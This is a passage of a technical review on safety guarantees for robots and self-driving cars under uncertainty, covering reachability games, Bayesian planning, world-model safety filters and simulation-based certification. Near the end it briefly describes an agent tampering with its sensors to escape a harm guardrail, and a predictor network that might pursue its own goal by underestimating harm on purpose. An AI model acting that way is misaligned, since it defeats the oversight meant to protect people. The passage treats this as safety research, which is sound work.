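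In a simulated living room, a person who wanted to be understood soon stepped sideways towards the goal, while a person who wanted to mislead the robot zigzagged. Bajcsy and colleagues also studied a robot that used gradient descent to update its estimate of how much a person cares about avoiding obstacles. When its initial estimate was high, the robot took about 4.7 seconds to learn that the person mostly wanted to reach the goal. With a better initial estimate, it could learn any of the possible preferences in less than 2.2 seconds. Designers can therefore use this calculation to choose a prior before deployment.

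In Bajcsy and colleagues' work, the robot only watches, so they can calculate how long learning may take but not how the robot should drive to speed it up. Hu and colleagues added the robot's own actions to the game.

### An exact solution in five dimensions

Hu and colleagues first tested the equation on a simplified highway crossing with five numbers in its information state: three for the car, one for the position of a person who could move only along a line, and one for the belief. The problem was small enough to solve accurately on a grid. They computed all four policies at the same grid resolution and ran each through 1,000 simulated trials, varying the starting positions, the prior and the person's hidden type.

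In one set of trials, the opponent respected the car's 20% threshold. In the other, it broke the inference hypothesis by using movements from types the car had assigned probabilities as low as 5%.

| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Drop the types that are unlikely now | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
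| Guard against every type forever | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Guard against the types that will still be plausible | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the hypothesis held, the belief-conditioned policy was as safe as the policy that assumed a fixed worst case, and about a quarter faster. The policy that assumed the most likely type was only 0.24 seconds faster than the belief-conditioned one, and it failed in one trial in nine.

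When the opponent violated the hypothesis, the belief-conditioned policy failed in 33 trials and the policy that dropped currently unlikely types failed in 37, so anticipating future beliefs no longer gave a clear safety advantage. The fixed worst-case policy still had no failures, because its list already included every movement the opponent used.

### Learning the solution to larger problems

Grids quickly become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Wang and colleagues' racing example also has five dimensions, and its grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. The full highway scene has eight dimensions, and adding three dimensions of 20 points each to the racing grid would bring the total to about 1.3 trillion. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions on standard hardware, and Hu puts it at seven. Each additional type the car considers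 adds a dimension for that type's probability, so belief-conditioned guarantees reach this limit sooner than ordinary ones.

For larger problems, Hu and colleagues used adversarial reinforcement learning, in which two policies improve by playing against each other in a simulator. Their method builds on ISAACS and uses three neural networks. The critic estimates the value of each situation, one policy controls the car and learns to raise that value, and the other controls the opponent and learns to lower it. The simulator runs the car's actual update rule at every step. If the opponent attempts a movement outside *Û*(*z*), the simulator replaces it with a permitted one.

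The training uses a slightly different equation. The original has more than one solution: a function equal to −100 everywhere satisfies it too, provided that the margin never falls below −100. A grid calculation avoids this by starting from *g*, but a neural network has no such protection. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ just below one, which gives

*V*(*z*) = (1 − γ) *g*(*x*) + γ min { *g*(*x*), maxₐ minᵤ *V*(*F*(*z*, *a*, *u*)) }.

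The discounted equation has a single solution, which approaches the original value function as γ approaches one. Wang and colleagues used 0.9995 in their racing example. If γ is too low, the equation gives too much weight to a state's present margin and can count the state as safe even when failure is unavoidable.

Hu and colleagues applied this method to a highway scene with 18 dimensions. The car did not know whether the person was a pedestrian or a Segway rider, or which of nine places the person was heading for. They tested each learned policy in 1,000 trials against each of four opponents. In the table, the first figure is the share of trials that ended in failure, and the figure in brackets is the share that either failed or ran past 10 seconds.

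| Opponent | Trust the most likely type | Drop the types that are unlikely now | Guard against every type forever | Guard against the types that will still be plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the car's belief, keeps to the hypothesis | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Exploits the car's belief, breaks the hypothesis | 62.5% (62.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
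| Hostile, but ignores the car's belief | 5.2% (5.2%) | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Walks to a goal with some random variation | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6.0% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

The belief-conditioned policy did best against three of the four opponents, including the one most like an ordinary person. But its failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4% when the opponent could break the hypothesis, more than four times the rate for the fixed worst case. A certifier who expects hostile people to study the car's software should weigh that figure heavily.

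Sometimes the car recovers from a broken hypothesis. Hu and colleagues describe one encounter in which the car began 92% sure that the person would not cross, but the person later turned abruptly towards a destination the car had set aside. The belief-conditioned car noticed in time and passed safely. Cars that trusted the most likely type or dropped the unlikely ones hit the person, and the fixed-worst-case car stopped and ran out of time. The 36.4% failure rate indicates that the belief-conditioned car cannot be relied on to recover this way.

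Hu's later paper gives a safe rate of 94.3% for the belief-conditioned policy and 77.7% for the fixed-worst-case policy in the same scene. These are exactly 100% minus the failure rates of 5.7% and 22.3%, so a certifier should not count them as an independent replication.

### Why the learned worst-case policy fails

The policy that guards against every type had no failures when Hu and colleagues solved the equation on a grid, but the learned version failed in up to 22.3% of trials. It failed in 5.2% of trials even against a person who was just walking somewhere. The learned version's worst-case assumption was no weaker, but a neural network only approximates the solution, and the proof of safety applies only to the solution itself.

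The proof proceeds one step at a time. If the car is in a state with a value of zero or more, some action keeps the value at zero or more whatever the opponent does, and the same is true at the next step. A single state that the network wrongly rates as safe can invalidate the proof. The learned driving policy may also choose a poor action in a state that really is safe. The car trains only against the attacks its training opponent finds, so if that opponent is weak, the car never practises against the stronger attacks that the equation covers.

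Some failures may instead come from trials that started outside the policy's safe set. A worst-case policy has no guarantee there, so such a trial could end in a crash even if the network had learned the solution perfectly. The safe set can be small when the opponent is allowed to do almost anything.

The learned worst-case policy failed more often against the opponent that kept to the hypothesis (22.3%) than against the one that broke it (8.1%), which is a sign of approximation error. An exact worst-case policy would never fail against either if it started inside its safe set. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't offer a theoretical guarantee when reinforcement learning approximates the solution.

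Better training helps with only part of this. *MADR* (2025), which proposes an alternative method, warns that ISAACS can be unstable or need a lot of data in complex problems. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related form of adversarial training converges if it starts close enough to a solution. This makes the outcome of training more predictable but doesn't show that the resulting policy is safe in every state.

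Learned value functions can be very accurate on smaller problems. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on their five-dimensional racing car, using the grid solution as the correct answer. Reinforcement learning wrongly labelled 1.45% of states as safe, and cars with the resulting filter avoided a collision in 99% of trials. DeepReach-style training, which penalises a network wherever it violates the continuous-time version of the equation, labelled almost no unsafe states as safe, and its filter succeeded in 99.6% of trials. The track had no opponent to learn about, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in the 18-dimensional game.

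A certifier needs to test the complete system as well as its map of safe states, because the system can perform badly even when the map has few errors. One hand-designed method in the same comparison wrongly labelled only 2.35% of states as safe, but cars using it avoided a collision in just 73% of trials. Wang and colleagues suspect that smoothing the method's safety function for use in the filter caused the problem.

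### A neural network as the update rule

Bayes' rule is simple enough to write into an equation, but many self-driving systems predict other vehicles with large neural networks. Hu and colleagues tested this case with Motion Transformer, a network that uses the last 1.1 seconds of a traffic scene to predict 64 possible trajectories for another vehicle, with a probability for each. The car's belief consisted of these probabilities and the actions that the trajectories implied. Adding eight numbers describing the two vehicles gave a state with 200 dimensions.

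The set *Û* consisted of actions within 2 metres per second squared of a predicted acceleration and 0.1 radians of a predicted steering angle. It left out any trajectory with a probability below 5%. The inference hypothesis therefore became a claim about the predictor's accuracy. It fails if the other driver brakes harder than any likely prediction allows for.

The test scene was an intersection from a dataset of real traffic published by the self-driving car company Waymo. In one encounter, an adversarial driver suddenly turned left across the car's path. The belief-conditioned car had slowed in anticipation and got through. The fixed-worst-case car also got through, but with more violent manoeuvres. A car that replanned using each new prediction collided. In other encounters from different starting positions, the fixed-worst-case car left the road.

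The adversary also used small changes in its own driving to greatly alter the network's predictions and intercept the car. Testing the predictor on recorded traffic would probably not reveal this weakness, because the recorded drivers weren't trying to exploit it.

Hu and colleagues report no failure rates for this case, which covers a single intersection. It shows that the method can run with a neural network as the update rule, but it is not strong evidence of safety. Even an exact solution over the 200 numbers would not necessarily give the guarantee that holds for Bayes' rule, because the network's next prediction depends on the recent history of the scene, which those numbers don't fully contain.

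### Recovering part of the guarantee

Several newer methods try to make learned solutions more trustworthy. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a bound on how much a trained network violates the reachability equation anywhere in the region of interest. Engineers can use this bound to derive one set that contains every unsafe state and another that contains only unsafe states. A certifier can then treat everything in the larger set as unsafe, though this rules out some safe states too.

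*ConDR* (2026) points out that such methods enlarge the whole unsafe set according to the worst error found anywhere. It instead trains the network towards a pessimistic solution, so that the computed unsafe set should cover the true one from the start.

Other work aims to handle problems with more dimensions. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate value functions on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. The method requires the next state to depend linearly on the control and the disturbance. Bayes' rule doesn't meet this requirement when written in probabilities, but it can when written in log-odds, as in the example where each observation added 2 − *u*. This works only if every type's speeds are equally spread out. Whether such methods work well for belief-conditioned guarantees is therefore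 an open question.

For systems whose own state is uncertain, *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) instead builds a safety filter directly on the belief and limits the probability of failure over an entire mission. For the highway scene, Hu keeps the learned filter and tests it statistically, which gives a probabilistic guarantee in place of the worst-case one.

### Reachability in learned representations

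All of these methods need someone to define the state and the failure set. That is reasonable for cars, but nobody has a good formula for when an open bag of sweets will spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) solves this problem by doing the calculation inside a world model. A world model is a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change after each action.

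Like the information state, the latent state summarises what the robot has observed so far. People label images as safe or failed, and a second network learns the margin function from these labels. Reinforcement learning then estimates the value function using the world model's predictions, so the robot can learn to avoid spills without causing more of them.

Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, where a grid computation gave the correct answer for comparison. Their image-based filter wrongly labelled 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. They then tested 250 starting states from which an exact controller could avoid the obstacle. The image-based policy succeeded from 240 of them, and a learned policy with access to the car's true position succeeded from 246.

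They also trained a world model on data in which the car never turned right. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. The error happened to be cautious, but it shows that the safe set depends on what the training data contained.

A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles. A policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and behaved differently when lifted. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the network recognised the new bags as similar objects but couldn't predict how they would move.

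Later work extends these filters. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show the robot an image of a new failure to avoid, and *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to a walking robot. The first filters switched abruptly to the fallback policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) describes a smoother version that doubled the rate at which robots completed their tasks.

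A more basic difficulty is that the latent state may leave out something important. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a world model can predict its next latent state well even after discarding every unstable part of the system's motion. No filter can react to a danger missing from its input. *When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with the related case in which the latent state is adequate but the predictions are wrong.

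The latent calculation also treats uncertainty differently from the Isaacs equation. When a world model gives several possible next states, Nakamura and colleagues average their values instead of taking the lowest. Suppose an action has a 95% chance of leading to a value of +1 and a 5% chance of leading to −5. The average is +0.7, so the filter allows the action, even though the action makes a spill unavoidable one time in twenty. Nakamura and colleagues note that taking the worst of several sampled predictions would be more cautious.

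## Computing a probability of safety with Bayesian planning

Reachability analysis determines whether the car can stay safe against every permitted movement. Bayesian planning computes how likely the car is to stay safe. It also plans over information states, but it averages over everything that might happen next, weighted by predicted probability, instead of assuming that an opponent chooses, as the Isaacs equation does.

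### Planning over information states

The standard model for this kind of planning is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the probability of each observation in each state. The system never sees the state directly. Instead, it keeps a belief over the possible states, which it updates by first predicting the possible effects of its action and then applying Bayes' rule to what it observes. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for future decisions, so a policy can choose actions from the belief alone.

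In a Bayes-adaptive problem, the hidden part of the state, such as a person's type, stays fixed during a run. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) applies this model to safety. Each run begins with a hidden task θ, drawn at random from a prior. The task can affect how the system moves, what earns it reward and what counts as failure.

Their safety value *Q*(*z*, *a*) is the probability that the system never enters the failure set if it takes action *a* in information state *z* and then follows the safest possible policy. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

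*Q*(*z*, *a*) = *s*(*z*) Σₒ *P*(*o* | *z*, *a*) *V*(*F*(*z*, *a*, *o*)), where *V*(*z*) = maxₐ *Q*(*z*, *a*).

- *s*(*z*) is 1 if the system is outside the failure set and 0 if it is inside, so a single failure makes the value zero whatever happens later.
- *P*(*o* | *z*, *a*) is the predicted probability of observation *o*. To get it, the planner works out how likely *o* is under each task and averages the results using the current belief.
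- *F*(*z*, *a*, *o*) is the next information state, including the updated belief.

The sum over observations replaces the opponent's minimum.

### Learning before acting

Suppose a system faces one of two tasks and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. One action is safe in the first task and causes a failure in the second, and another action does the reverse. If the system acts at once, its best choice is safe with probability 0.90. It could instead probe first, which causes a failure with probability 0.01 and otherwise reveals the task. Probing and then taking the safe action for that task is safe with probability 0.99 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.99, so the system should probe first. The equation already accounts for what the system will learn from the probe, so it doesn't need a separate reward for curiosity.

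Reachability analysis handles this choice badly. A fixed worst-case analysis rejects both options because either could fail. A belief-conditioned guarantee with a 20% threshold excludes the second task and certifies acting immediately, even though doing so fails one time in ten.

A probe is only worth its risk if the result could change what the system does. Suppose the probe is right three times out of four, like the camera in the earlier example. Even after a reading that points to the second task, the first task is still three times as likely as the second, so the system takes the same action it would have taken without the probe and gains nothing from the 1% risk. For a single probe to be better than acting immediately in this example, it has to be right at least 91% of the time.

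The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory of dual control around 1960. He pointed out that steering a system can conflict with probing it to learn how it behaves. Solving the Bellman equation exactly would balance the two optimally, but this is rarely possible, so engineers often have to decide separately how much probing to allow.

### What a discount factor hides

Like the Isaacs equation, this Bellman equation has more than one solution, so Li and colleagues use a discount factor γ too:

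*Q*(*z*, *a*) = *s*(*z*) [(1 − γ) + γ Σₒ *P*(*o* | *z*, *a*) *V*(*F*(*z*, *a*, *o*))].

The discounted value is the probability that a run would end before the system fails if the run had probability 1 − γ of ending after every step. With γ = 0.99, such a run would last about 100 steps on average.

A system that fails with probability 0.001 at every step will certainly fail eventually, so its true safety value is zero. Its discounted value is (1 − γ) ÷ (1 − 0.999γ), which is 0.91 when γ is 0.99, 0.50 when γ is 0.999 and 0.09 when γ is 0.9999. If the system takes ten steps a second, the value of 0.91 describes its safety over roughly ten seconds.

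Discounting can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a second system has a 10% chance of failing on its first step and never fails after that. Its true value is 0.90, and its discounted value at γ = 0.99 is 0.901. The first system has a discounted value of 0.910, so an algorithm that maximises discounted value will choose the system that is certain to fail.

As in reachability analysis, the error shrinks as γ approaches one, but Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify how close γ has to be. A certifier should ask for γ and the length of a time step, and check that the imagined run is at least as long as the journeys the certificate will cover.

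### A learned safety value

Computing exact beliefs is impractical for complex systems, so Li and colleagues train a neural network, the encoder, to replace them. The encoder takes the history of the run so far and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over a short list of numbers that represents the task. They also train one pair of networks to earn reward and another to stay safe. If the estimated safety of a proposed action is below a threshold close to one, the system takes the safety policy's action instead. All the weights stay fixed during use, so the system adapts only through the encoder's output, which changes as the history grows.

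They tested the method on two benchmarks using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, with three training runs for each method. In the first benchmark, the robot had to discover whether running forwards or backwards earned reward while keeping its speed below 6. In the second, it had to match an unknown target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so it could not reach some targets safely.

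PEARL, a standard method with no safety mechanism, earned high rewards, but the robot often broke the speed limit. Adding a constraint on the average number of violations helped, but the robot still broke the speed limit regularly. Li and colleagues' method kept violations near zero while earning competitive rewards.

These results don't guarantee that the trained robot is safe, because the theorems assume exact beliefs and the algorithm approximates both the beliefs and the safety values. The tasks also differ only in what earns reward. The robot's body and speed limit stay the same, so a movement that is safe in one task is safe in all of them. The results are therefore good evidence that a robot can stay safe while learning what its job is, but weak evidence that it can do so while learning what is dangerous.

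The algorithm also departs from the theory by sampling one guess about the task at each step and using only that guess to evaluate the proposed action. The safety network receives no information about how widely the guesses vary. In the 0.9/0.1 example, such a system would usually sample the first task and act at once, with no reason to probe.

### Limits that hold after every observation

A system's average probability of safety can be acceptable even though some observations would leave it in a bad position. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) requires a policy to reach its goal and stay within its risk limit whatever it observes.

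In one example, a robot has to pick up a cup. The final probability that it holds the cup must be above 80%, and the probability of a collision must stay below 20%. Its left hand succeeds 90% of the time and its right hand 85%, and both have a 10% chance of a collision. A planner that maximises expected reward always picks the left hand. But if the robot then sees no cup in that hand, the probability of a collision rises to 28% and the probability of success falls to 72%, which breaks both limits. The method picks the right hand because only that choice stays within both limits whatever the robot sees.

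This choice may not be safer, because both hands are equally likely to cause a collision. The 0.28 reflects what the robot has found out. If the robot used its left hand with its camera switched off, its estimate of the collision risk would stay at 0.10 and it would pass. A limit on what a system believes can therefore reward it for not looking, so a certificate that uses such a limit should also specify which observations the system must make.

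If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a policy exists that reaches its goal with the required probability. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki therefore limit the number of steps. Their algorithm finds one promising sequence of actions and observations, then checks for each step whether the robot could still succeed if it observed something else. In a simulated kitchen with 24 cells and a limit of 20 steps, there were about 10²¹ possible plans, and the algorithm had to check only around 120 in the largest test. Its running time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

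Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, avoid searching for a policy. They look for a barrier certificate, a function *B* of time and belief with three properties:

- *B* is negative at the starting belief.
- *B* is positive, at the time of interest, for any belief that puts more than a probability λ on the failure set.
- *B* never increases from one step to the next, whatever the system does or observes.

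If such a function exists, the belief can't move from the first region to the second. Bayes' rule is a ratio of two polynomials, so a computer can search for *B* among polynomials too. The result holds for any policy, so it is useful when engineers expect to retrain the main policy. But if some careless sequence of actions could break the limit, no such function exists, so Ahmadi and colleagues also give a version for a single fixed policy.

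The limit λ applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole journey can be much higher. Modelling failure as permanent prevents this, because the probability of failure at the end then includes every earlier failure.

### Tracking possibilities without probabilities

The controller in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) tracks which states are still possible, without using probabilities, and has to be safe in all of them.

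In one example, a robot flies towards a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. A beacon gives the robot a single reading of its height, which is either 1 too high or 1 too low, and the robot doesn't know which. It can still get through safely by remembering the reading, adjusting it as it climbs or descends, and steering until the adjusted reading is between 1 and 2. Its true height is then either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, so it will pass through a door without ever finding out which one.

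The hard part is deciding what to remember, because the number of possible sets of states can be infinite. Pan and colleagues' tool, Verena, looks for a compact summary in short safe runs, such as the adjusted reading, and then solves an ordinary safety game over the values of that summary. It solved 29 of 30 test problems involving drones, robots, landers and computer networks, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. In a wider set of 45 problems, it solved 44 using summaries it had worked out itself, but only 27 when it had to remember the last three observations instead.

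For some problems, the answer was a proof that no safe strategy exists. This is useful to a certifier because it means that more training won't help and the designers need a better sensor or a narrower set of conditions.

The tool can also produce a safe form of dual control. In one network problem, a sender didn't know the available bandwidth and was allowed to exceed it by at most one unit. Verena's strategy raised the sending rate one unit at a time until data was lost, so even a failed probe stayed within the limit. When news of losses arrived one round late, the sender waited for the result of each probe before raising the rate again.

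This approach works well when observations rule out possibilities, but it helps much less when the evidence is noisy. A camera that is right three times out of four can never rule out either type of person, so the car has to keep guarding against the fast type however many slow readings it collects, as it would under a fixed worst-case assumption.

### Bounding harm with the theories that remain plausible

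Averages can also mislead when a system has several theories about how the world works. Suppose ten theories explain the data equally well. Nine predict that an action is harmless and one predicts certain harm. The average probability of harm is 10%, but if the tenth theory is right, the true probability is 100%.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that evaluates each action using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The guardrail ranks theories by their current probability, highest first. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory above it.

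If the true theory has prior probability *p* and α is less than δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set forever. While it is there, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true harm probability. The guardrail can therefore limit the true risk even when the correct theory is unknown.

The proof uses one divided by the probability that the system gives to the true theory. If the data come from that theory, this number doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. A positive quantity that behaves like this has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So there is at most a δ chance that the true theory's probability will ever fall below δ*p*.

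The same result helps engineers choose a threshold for the inference hypothesis. In the earlier worked example, the car starts at 50–50 and drops a type when its probability falls below 0.2. Setting δ*p* to 0.2 gives δ = 0.4, so the car will at some point drop the person's true type in at most 40% of encounters. If the camera's errors are independent and the car can take unlimited readings, the exact figure is 11%. With a threshold of 0.01, the bound is 2% and the exact figure is 0.4%. The bound is loose, but engineers can calculate it before they have any test data.

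Neither the bound nor the inference hypothesis covers a fast person who deliberately imitates a slow gait. Such a person doesn't behave as the model of fast people predicts, so the true theory isn't on the car's list.

A small prior on the true theory makes the guardrail very cautious. If that prior is one in a million and the designers want δ to be 1%, α must be below one in a hundred million. The guardrail then has to consider extremely unlikely theories, and some of them will predict harm from almost any action.

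Bengio and colleagues found this problem even in a small experiment. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps and tried to earn high rewards, but a reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the run. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α near one, it caused explosions often. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the plain average, so the extra safety came mainly from stopping the agent from acting at all.

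Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often died when the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm, because 25 actions at that limit would cause an explosion in 93% of runs.

Pessimism can protect against sensor tampering better than averaging can. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the system's sensors record harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the sensors work. An agent could exploit this by tampering with the sensors, because the second theory would predict no harm. If both theories are in the plausible set and the first theory predicts harm from tampering, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt.

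### When the truth is not on the list

The bound holds only if the system's list of theories includes the true one and gives it a prior probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned blog post, argues that nobody can check this without having already solved the safety problem. An engineer would have to know that the system's picture of the world is good enough, which is what the guarantee was meant to establish.

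The post also argues that the guarantee disappears completely if the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial reply: when observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the system's belief settles on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth, even if none is exactly right. But this result is about prediction and doesn't restore the bound on harm. A theory could predict ordinary traffic better than every other theory and still be badly wrong about a child running out from behind a bus, because that hardly ever appears in the data.

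The objection is strongest for systems with open-ended tasks. For a car approaching a crossing, engineers can list the kinds of road user, record thousands of road users and check whether the list accounts for how they move. This can't prove the list is complete, but it provides evidence that engineers can collect without relying on the guarantee. Nobody has a comparable list for everything an AI agent with internet access might encounter. Bengio and colleagues suggest using partial theories, similar to the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world, but they leave this as an open problem.

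Later work concentrates on a different risk. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the network learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. A guardrail uses its estimates to withhold answers that would raise the probability of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

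Such a guardrail would be useless if the network had developed a goal of its own and underestimated harm on purpose. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this to *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks among all those with a similar training error, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%. The paper argues that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which few networks would make by chance. It argues that *C* is small because training never rewards the network for what happens after it gives an answer.

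This doesn't answer the objection about a missing theory. The theorem measures danger by the ideal Bayesian estimate, and the paper treats separately whether that estimate would reflect a real hazard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit behind the work, also excludes one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems built on the predictor. A safety certificate would have to cover both, since an honest mistake can cause as bad an accident as a deliberate act.

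### When the prior is wrong

A prior can include all the possibilities and still give them the wrong probabilities. In the 0.9/0.1 example, suppose the second task comes up 30% of the time. Acting at once is then safe in 70% of runs, while probing first is still safe in 99%. The safety of a plan that checks before it acts depends much less on the prior.

An overconfident prior can lead the system to skip a useful check. If the system assigns prior probabilities of 0.995 and 0.005 to the two tasks, acting at once appears safe with probability 0.995, compared with 0.99 for probing first, so it acts without probing. If the second task actually comes up 10% of the time, the system will fail in 10% of runs, ten times as often as if it had probed.

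*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) analyses what happens when engineers train a controller under one prior, freeze it and use it under another. The paper is about finding the best option, but its reasoning also applies to safety. The frozen controller's success rate on each task stays the same, and only the mix of tasks changes. If the average failure rate in training is at most δ, and no task comes up more than *c* times as often in use as in training, the failure rate in use is at most *c*δ.

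Suppose one person in 100 at ordinary crossings uses a mobility scooter, and a car hits every scooter user but nobody else. Its average failure rate is 1% at those crossings, but 20% outside a hospital where one person in five uses a scooter. A certifier who receives only the average would miss this increase, so the certificate should also give the failure rate for each type of person.

### Averaging compared with the worst case

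The car that has seen two slow readings shows how the two approaches differ. It gives the fast type a probability of 0.10 and needs one more second to pass. Under the belief-conditioned guarantee, the car may drive on if the person is 6 metres from the crossing point but must brake if the person is 4.5 metres from it.

To average, the car also needs to know how often fast people start running. Suppose a fast person who is walking has a 5% chance of starting to run in each half second. From 6 metres away, the person reaches the crossing point in time only by running from the start, so the risk is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. From 4.5 metres, the person can also start half a second later and still arrive in time, so the risk is about 1%. Averaging gives a small risk in both cases, whereas the belief-conditioned guarantee permits only one of them. But if the true chance of starting to run is 20%, the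 risks are 2% and 3.6%, and the calculation gives no way to detect the error.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What has to be right | Main cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-conditioned reachability | Each type's possible movements, the update rule and the inference hypothesis | Exact solutions only up to six or seven dimensions | No failure, whatever permitted movements the person makes |
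| Bayesian safety value | The prior and the probability of everything each type might do | Exact beliefs and values are usually out of reach | A probability of safety, averaged over the prior |
| Limits after every observation | The same probabilities | Grows exponentially with the number of steps, or needs a suitable barrier function | A limit on the risk as the system estimates it |
| Tracking possible states | A complete list of possible states and changes | Finding a compact summary to remember | No failure in any possible state, or a proof that this can't be done |
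| Harm bound | A list that includes the true theory, and a minimum for its prior probability | Finding all the plausible theories during operation | With probability 1 − δ, a limit on the harm from each action |

Reachability needs less information about people than Bayesian planning does, because it covers any behaviour within the stated limits. A Bayesian safety value is correct only if people behave in the predicted proportions, but the Bayesian method can compare two options that both carry some risk and work out whether a probe is worthwhile.

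A designer can average over some uncertainties and assume the worst case for others in the same analysis. Sensor noise and icy roads don't respond to the car's software, so engineers can measure how often they occur and average over them. People can learn how the car behaves and exploit it, which may make the frequencies measured before deployment inaccurate. It is therefore safer to assume the worst case for people's movements wherever the car can still do its job under that assumption.

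## Testing the computed guarantee by simulation

Neither kind of calculation gives a proof for the 18-dimensional highway crossing. A neural network only approximates the value function, and the car sometimes recognises a person's type too late, which violates the inference hypothesis. Engineers can still simulate the complete system many times, count the failures and work out how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. Hu certifies the belief-conditioned filter this way. The procedure extends one from Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), which tests learned safe sets without an opponent or a belief.

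### From a count of failures to a bound

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a cut-off *c* and keep only the information states with a learned value of at least *c*. With an exact value function, *c* could be zero. A higher cut-off leaves room for the network's errors.
2. Draw *N* starting states from this set at random, each independently of the others. No formula describes the set, so the computer draws states from a wider region and discards those with too low a value.
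3. Simulate an encounter from each starting state for a fixed time, with the filter, the main policy, the update rule and an opponent all running.
4. Record the lowest margin *g*(*x*) in each run. A run with a negative margin is a failure. Count the failures, *k*.
5. Find the smallest failure rate *p* that satisfies

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ *C*(*N*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

Here *C*(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick which *i* of the *N* runs fail, and *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ is the probability that exactly those runs fail and the others succeed. The whole sum is the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer if the true failure rate is *p*. When this probability is no more than β, a system that fails at rate *p* would hardly ever produce such a good result. (Hu writes *p* as ε and *c* as δ.)

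The certificate then states, with confidence 1 − β, that the fraction of encounters that end in failure is at most *p*. β is the chance that this bound is wrong because the sampled starting states happened to be unusually easy.

When there are many runs, choosing a very small β barely weakens the guarantee. In an example from Lin and Bansal, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed. With β = 0.1, this gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the learned safe set is safe. Reducing β to 10⁻¹⁶ lowers that bound only to about 99.97%.

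If no run fails, the formula simplifies to (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≤ β, and *p* is roughly ln(1/β) ÷ *N*. Hu uses β = 0.00001, for which ln(1/β) is about 11.5, so 20,000 runs without a failure can certify a failure rate of at most about 0.06%. At that rate, a car that met ten such people a day could still fail about once every six months. Certifying a rate of one in a million would take about 11.5 million runs without a failure. At ten seconds per run, that is more than three and a half years of simulated driving.

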